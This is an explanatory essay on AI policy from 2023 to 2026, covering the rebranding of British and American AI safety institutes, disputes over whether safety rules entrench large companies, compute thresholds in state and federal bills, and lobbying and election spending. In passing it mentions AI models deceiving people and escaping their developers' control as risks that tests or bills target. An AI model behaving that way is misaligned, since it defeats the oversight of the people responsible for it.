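In government, critics can point to something that officials removed. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", as The Independent later recalled. The summit he hosted at Bletchley Park that November already focused more on extreme risks, with three of its four roundtables on risk covering subjects connected to catastrophe and one covering democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said exaggerated fears for humanity's existence must not distract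 policymakers.

On 14 February 2025 the UK's new government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

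Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute saw a turn towards defence and warned that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) responded to the worry about bias in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, saying that his department was handling it through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government therefore moved responsibility for bias rather than abandoning it outright, although a funding challenge is a weaker tool than an institute that tests models before release.

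The timing suggests that fear of extinction did not cause the institute to drop bias from its remit. Bias was part of the remit in 2023, when the prime minister was hosting a summit largely about catastrophe. It was dropped 15 months later, when ministers were talking about growth and security. The change also came days after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. The institute also kept or added fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms. The government was separating crime from discrimination, with little regard to how far off a harm might be.

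Safety advocates bear some responsibility for the result. They had spent years arguing that governments should rank AI's risks by severity, and the announcement justified dropping bias by the need to study "the most serious risks". They had also staffed and equipped an institute to test for weapons and hacking, so ministers who wanted a security agency already had most of one. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, it can't have been doing much about bias even while Sunak's promise stood, and the neglect would have begun when the government was paying attention to extinction.

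### The American version

The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the preceding months, the institute's staff had not received invitations to Paris, according to Axios, and the administration had targeted them in its mass dismissal of recently hired officials. Most of them were recent hires because the institute was new. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". It said the centre would test for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

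The following month the White House, in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its guide to managing AI risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the guide did not specifically mention misinformation. In May 2026 the institute removed "safety" from the name of a consortium that began in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National (2026) reports that the group will now focus on innovation and adoption, and that officials linked the change to the president's plan.

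This is poor evidence that concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms, because the Trump administration was hostile to both. The word "demonstrable" excludes many worries about superintelligence, and Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax. Biological, chemical and cyber risks stayed on the agenda because national security officials already cared about them. National security politics and the campaign against diversity programmes are enough to explain the American changes, without any influence from the safety movement.

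### Do the two concerns compete or help each other?

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This is possible because a summit has a fixed number of sessions, and a testing institute that hires a virologist can't spend that salary on a sociologist.

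Laws can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. At the end of October 2023, when extinction was getting about as much attention as it ever has, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, regulates AI in hiring, and makes developers of the most capable general models assess systemic risks. In 2025 California passed one law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and another on companion chatbots. None of these legislatures seems to have treated one kind of harm as a reason to ignore the other. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed its protections against both.

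Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, used to make the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought the argument hadn't held up for advocacy groups. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

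Work on extinction risk and work on present harms could benefit each other more, because they often need the same tools. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that watching a model's behaviour may not be enough to tell whether it is deceiving people or whether it discriminates, since some definitions of discrimination depend on how a decision was made. Learning to read a model's inner workings would help with both. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that a model passes only if it resists misuse and treats groups fairly.

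Some people who worry about extinction now make the opposite complaint, that bias is the distraction. They say American conservatives came to associate the word "safety" with censorship and diversity policies, and stopped listening before anyone could explain the risk of catastrophe. Lutnick's statement makes this believable. It also suggests another explanation for the British decision, that ministers dropped bias partly so that Washington would tolerate the rest of the institute's work. No public document shows this, but if it is true, present harms were dropped because they had become a political liability, and the people worried about catastrophe were content with that.

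An official who must choose between the virologist and the sociologist has to rank extinction risk against present harms, and the ranking depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Anyone who calls either concern a distraction has already assumed an answer to that question.

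## Does AI safety regulation protect the largest companies?

Critics say the largest AI companies want safety laws because smaller rivals can't afford to comply with them. This is a charge of regulatory capture. The best-known account of the idea is by the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation they want and use it to keep newcomers out.

A company can ask for strict rules that hurt its rivals, or for weak rules that prevent stricter ones. Critics accuse Anthropic of doing both, sometimes over the same bill.

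### How a fixed cost favours a large company

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire auditors and report incidents, and complying costs each one $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent of it on compliance. A company with revenue of $10 million spends half, and will probably close or sell itself, and others like it will probably never start. If the small company's customers then move to the large one, the large company may gain more than the $5 million it spends on compliance.

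Legislators can exempt companies with revenue below, say, $500 million:

| Annual revenue | Cost without the exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 1% | Nothing |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption spares the smallest companies this expense. A challenger with $600 million in revenue still pays about 17 times the share that the giant pays, though 0.83 per cent is unlikely to ruin it. A company approaching $500 million also has a reason to stop growing, because passing that threshold costs it $5 million at once. And a revenue test exempts a lab that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing, even if it is training a dangerous model.

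Delays also hurt start-ups. If a regulator takes three months to approve a model, a start-up with nine months of cash loses a third of the time it has left.

Some duties also apply to each model instead of each company. If testing costs $1 million per model, a lab that sells one model to everybody pays $1 million, while a consultancy that builds a custom model for each of 200 clients pays $200 million. A revenue exemption doesn't help the consultancy if it is large.

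### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best-measured case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The law made it riskier for websites to share visitors' data with the outside vendors they use for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed about 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17 per cent on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall change faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

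Other studies found more lasting damage. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues reported in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, in which case the law was working as intended. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that the GDPR cut the profits of companies exposed to it by about 8 per cent. They found that small technology companies lost nearly twice that proportion, while large ones had no measurable loss.

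The GDPR is only a loose guide to the effects of AI safety laws, because it applies to nearly everyone who handles Europeans' personal data, from Google to a village dentist, whereas most AI safety laws apply only to developers of the largest models. But exempting small developers wouldn't stop customers from avoiding them. In the vendor study, websites probably dropped small vendors because they feared being liable for what those vendors did. A bank might likewise prefer a language model that had passed an official test, and a small developer exempt from testing would have no certificate to show.

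Drug approval is closer to what some AI companies now propose. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that American drug regulation had made small companies' research far less productive. Large companies suffered much less, and gained sales as their competition shrank. The regulation may still have been worthwhile, because it gave patients better evidence that their medicines worked.

### What the AI laws require

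Legislators have mostly tried to spare small developers by imposing legal duties only above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic calculation. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $14 million and 10<sup>26</sup> about $140 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

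| | California's SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | Signed, 2025 | Signed, 2025 | In application since August 2025 |
| Threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations costing over $100 million | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the strictest duties |
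| Exemption by revenue | None | Heaviest duties start at $500 million | Heaviest duties start at $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, reasonable care to prevent mass harm | Published safety framework, reports on new models and incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Much like SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, security, incident reports |
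| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage of $500 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it exempted smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, though that exemption protected small companies.

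SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it, Andreessen Horowitz criticised it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply with federal or European arrangements instead.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in June 2025 that the bill's multimillion-dollar fines could endanger smaller companies. The sponsor replied that the bill didn't apply to them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53, and by then both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

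In Europe, some of the fiercest opposition came from Mistral, then a small French start-up less than a year old, which lobbied in 2023 against binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with those rules, while Meta refused. The European rules also place lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, on general-purpose models far below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. The European rules reach more small companies than any of the other three sets of rules.

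Good estimates of compliance costs are scarce. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the work required by the original RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or the work of one employee or a little more. The EU's 2021 cost study, which predates the EU's rules for general-purpose models, estimated that a company selling high-risk AI would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system and about €71,000 a year to run it. SB 1047 would presumably have cost more, because of its audits and the threat of lawsuits.

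Even a compliance cost of several million dollars would be small compared with the cost of building a frontier system, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It says only five to ten American companies build such systems. A company that can spend $140 million on computation for one model can afford a compliance officer, so the argument that fixed compliance costs protect the largest companies applies poorly to current state laws.

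### The quarrel between Sacks and Amodei

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, began his campaign against Anthropic in October 2025. He accused Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), who had long experience of corporate spin, judged that Clark and Dario Amodei meant what they said.

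Amodei answered that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would be foolish to harm them. The exemption is a good answer, but the argument about customers is weaker because most start-ups that buy from Anthropic build products on its models, while the companies that regulation supposedly harms train their own.

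In August 2026 the two argued again, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn, Amodei replied to Baker in a public post that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's capabilities. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed this on the cost of computation. He also thought Silicon Valley libertarians were too quick to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. In the exchange that followed, Sacks predicted that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, and said that frontier AI was too powerful to centralise.

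Kahn took Amodei's side and compared AI with restaurants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often says that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI, yet the city has over 3,000 restaurants, so regulation and competition can coexist. But almost anyone with a modest loan can open a sandwich shop, so the restaurant industry can lose many potential competitors to paperwork and still have plenty left. Frontier AI has so few potential competitors that losing even a few could leave too little competition.

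In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they wished, without an antitrust waiver or an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

By October Sacks had a more specific complaint, about a bill that Anthropic had drafted. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier models, and he warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post). On 30 November he estimated that leading models use about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns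 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

This argument is much better than the one about fear-mongering. If 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $14 million, a well-funded start-up can already reach the threshold, and more will be able to as chips get cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Within a few years, a law that used this threshold alone would no longer be limited to frontier models.

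But a higher threshold can miss capable models, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones at the end of 2024, took only about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train by outside estimates, which is below even the European threshold. Legislators could combine a low compute threshold with a revenue test, which would protect start-ups. Alternatively, they could add a test of what the model can do, which would follow the danger more closely but require someone to measure the model's abilities.

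Sacks also said on 30 November that compliance has fixed costs which big labs can absorb, "especially when their product is a single model family". He thought the approach would fail for the "long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*. The consultancy with 200 clients has this problem if each custom model counts as a new frontier model, which depends on how legislators draft the definition. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Hardly any business that adapts a model to its own paperwork would use that much. California's definition is less clear. It adds the computation for later fine-tuning to that of the original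 training, so someone could argue that a company that slightly adjusts a giant open-weight model has produced a frontier model.

Safety advocates answer, according to VandeHei and Allen, that people can download small models and customise them in ways that leave few guardrails. This supports placing some duty on whoever customises a model, but requiring full frontier testing for every insurance company's claims assistant would be an absurd way to impose it.

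### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and that early rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for the government to regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block unsafe ones.

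The November essay goes further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what Amodei wants Congress to require:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use.
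3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would work inside frontier labs with roughly the access that employees have.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company might have to wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The risk assessments, tests and evaluators are mostly fixed costs, so they favour large companies unless the law exempts small ones. The waiting period has the opposite effect, because it hurts a company more the further ahead it is. A lab whose models are two generations behind has no stronger model to wait for, and the delay gives followers time to catch up.

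Whether pacing AI development protects the leading company depends on the kind of limit. A ceiling on the most advanced models would let other companies catch up, but a limit on how much each company may improve in a year would preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei hasn't settled which kind to use, and the choice matters more to Anthropic's rivals than the cost of any audit.

Amodei says no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, since one defector could endanger the public even if every other company behaved well. That is a good reason for a law to cover every company that can build a dangerous model, but not a reason to cover other companies.

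### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates were furious because it seemed too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

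*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to be cheap and undemanding. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. Hashim says the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

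Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws. An earlier version of the act proposed a three-year override, and a safety group criticised that version too as inadequate, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But Anthropic's draft went further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

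A single national rule may help start-ups more than it helps Google, because complying with several different state laws is a fixed cost. Large companies benefit when the national rule is weaker than the state laws it replaces. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied Amodei's essay of the same name, had said that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. In 2025 Amodei had also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The draft is hard to reconcile with either position.

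OpenAI had already shown a similar preference. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of the system would depend on.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill, saying that its damage thresholds came from California law, that it left developers' liability under state common law intact, and that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the language on state laws and welcomed discussion of the rest. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that the government needs to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters might be irreversible.

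Anthropic had reason to fear government abuse. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model, in a way that Mowshowitz agrees was terrible and ad hoc. Hashim concludes that Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious government, which is a more convincing explanation than a plot against start-ups. A high bar for blocking models protects every developer, but it most benefits companies whose models are powerful enough that a government might want to block them.

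In his principles six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for government-licensed evaluators and for the power to block training as well as releases. Both proposals are much stronger than the draft, but they are only principles, and a company's influence on the detailed text of a bill usually gets less attention than its chief executive's essays.

### Does a company's support show that a rule serves it?

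Sacks infers from Anthropic's support for regulation that regulation serves Anthropic, but support is weak evidence of a company's motives when sincere and cynical companies would both probably give it. A sincere company would support a good safety law, and a cynical one might support the same law if it expected to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere company would back a particular law 90 per cent of the time and a cynical one 60 per cent. Someone who first thought the company equally likely to be either should, on learning that it backs the law, raise the chance that it is sincere from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent.

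A law can be good even if some of its supporters are selfish. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both favoured banning Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because closed shops sent them customers. Whether the ban was good for a town depended on its effects on things like drinking, crime and churchgoing, whatever the bootleggers' motives.

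Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A critic has to say what the public interest requires, show that the policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused it. SB 53 is a weak example of capture by this test. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little new work from it and gave it a commercial advantage by obliging competitors to do the same. But the competitors with the heaviest duties were companies like Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the law does little to protect the largest companies from competition.

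SB 1047 is even harder to explain as capture, because three of the richest AI developers fought it. They evidently expected the bill to harm them more than its burden on small rivals would help them. Neither their opposition to SB 1047 nor Anthropic's support for SB 53 proves whether either bill was good or bad. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047, invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks is a venture capitalist, so critics of regulation have interests too.

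The leaked draft comes closest to meeting the test. Anthropic says the public needs a way to stop dangerous models, but the draft it wrote would have made stopping them difficult. Congress hasn't passed it, so this was at most an attempt.

A company's actions are better evidence of its motives when safety and profit conflict. In a reply reproduced by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than California eventually passed, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. If true, this is better evidence of sincerity than the endorsement itself, though it rests on the company's own account. The leaked draft is evidence against its sincerity. Anthropic seems willing to accept costly rules when it can predict them, and much less willing to give the government discretion over its products.

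### Liability and existing law

Some people who distrust the large AI companies would rather enforce existing laws. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argued in a 2023 New York Times essay that American agencies already had the power to act against AI companies that commit fraud, discriminate or suppress competition. She and other regulators declared that existing laws had no exemption for AI. In December 2023 the commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2024 it acted against several companies for deceptive uses of AI and examined big technology companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

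Fines and lawsuits that follow harm avoid most of the fixed-cost problem, because a company that does no harm has no audit to pay for. They can also reach companies too small to be covered by frontier AI laws. But enforcement depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission restricted Rytr, a writing service it accused of making fake reviews easy to produce, but it set that order aside in December 2025 under new leadership.

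Sacks, like Khan, prefers to rely on existing law, but for nearly opposite reasons, as he mainly wants to avoid a new regulator. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 European law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not negligence. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends. But the EU is adding liability alongside its rules for general-purpose models, whereas Sacks wants liability instead of an approval process.

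Liability works badly for very large disasters. A start-up worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, so even if it were sure to be sued, it would have little more reason to prevent $1 billion of damage than $50 million. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would want to inspect the models, which brings back some of the fixed costs. After the disaster that safety advocates fear most, courts might no longer exist. These problems are a reason to set rules in advance for the few companies able to cause such a disaster, and to rely on ordinary liability for everyone else.

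## Who pays for influence over AI policy, and what has it achieved?

AI companies hire lobbyists and finance election campaigns. Foundations that fear an AI catastrophe pay for think-tank research and for advisers inside government, and people who share their fear have begun paying for election advertising too. Critics of the companies say industry money keeps the rules weak, while critics of the foundations say foundation money has filled Washington with people who hold one unusual view of AI. Some of these groups' spending is fairly easy to trace, but its effect on policy is much harder to establish, because officials rarely admit that money changed their minds and donors tend to support people who already agreed with them.

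### How companies reach policymakers

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) is the fullest study of the companies' methods. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers, grantmakers and others who knew AI policy, but contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also reviewed earlier writing on regulatory capture and defined it more broadly than Stigler did, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so weak rules can count as well as strict ones.

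The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (out of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions, for example by warning that regulation would help China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings and dinners, and lobby through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund laboratories and professorships, or supply the computing power that researchers need | 10 |
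| Information management | Withhold facts about models and training data, and publicise flattering examples | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' admiration for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor articles and host events with news organisations | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to candidates, or offer favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the bodies that write technical standards | 1 |
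| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

The experts also mentioned other channels of influence, including personal networks, public relations campaigns, influence over private auditors, and the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

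Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, as Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing. One of the three thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts also did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy at that point.

The counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, which may have little to do with how well it works. Only four experts named donations, but the interviews took place in early 2024, before any large AI super PAC existed. The sample was small and not random. Wei and colleagues looked only at companies, so their study doesn't show whether foundations have more influence or less. Wei was a fellow at the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for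 the work. RAND had by then accepted millions from Open Philanthropy. There is no sign that this affected the findings, but RAND would have been an awkward place from which to investigate foundations.

Lobbying records show that industry had a much larger presence than other groups. In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with companies. OpenAI increased its federal lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, when Anthropic spent about as much. Meta spent roughly $26 million in 2025, although it lobbies on many other subjects. Even that is a tiny fraction of what Meta spends on data centres. Companies can get a lot of access for little money, partly because,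 as one interviewee explained, elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists.

### Advisers whom safety donors pay for

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon described a network of AI advisers in Washington whose salaries were funded by Open Philanthropy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded the year before, had placed more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This arrangement is common in Washington. Congressional offices have small budgets and few staff who understand machine learning, so they welcome experts whom someone else pays. These experts brief members and may help draft questions, letters and bills.

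Critics told Politico that the network was directing Congress's attention towards extinction risk and away from present harms, and that this suited the leading labs. The funders had ties to those labs. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and later went to work there.

Horizon replied that it promotes no particular policy, and it says host offices choose their fellows and direct their work. Open Philanthropy has said since 2016 that it funds work on AI risk because it considers the risk serious and neglected. Even if both statements are true, they don't fully answer the complaint, because a fellowship can influence policy by selecting people who already worry about catastrophe, without telling them what to think.

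Companies do this too. That December, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a programme that placed AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that extra technical expertise made an office somewhat less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, fellows could make a bill stricter or looser, depending on where they came from.

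The best evidence that safety donors' money influenced an official text comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological risks, had helped to draft the order. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the kind of rule that RAND's researchers favoured. RAND says that it responds to officials' requests and that donors don't decide its conclusions.

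The White House had its own reasons for the rule. That July, it had already persuaded the main labs to promise safety tests, and requiring them to report the results was an obvious next step. RAND's staff probably affected the details more than the decision. Trump revoked the order, but one of its details survived in California and New York, which later used the same number of operations in their laws.

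By 2026 the safety movement was also spending heavily on elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on congressional candidates of both parties by mid-October. Some donors were AI researchers giving their own money, including one at OpenAI. Guardrails Alliance, a group that technology workers support, had raised $11.7 million. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had been funding safety groups for years, but many of these election donors were new. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi he started giving because he feared that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would frighten politicians into silence.

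### What the election money bought

He was referring to Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, and advocates light regulation and one national set of AI rules in place of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

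Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million himself, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition is less strict than it sounds, because if Anthropic covers a group's other costs, other donors' money can go to elections.

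The two networks' biggest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's slightly lower count is $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI regulation.

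After that, the industry became more cautious. Sledge found at the end of October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one such race, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had already said before the vote that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

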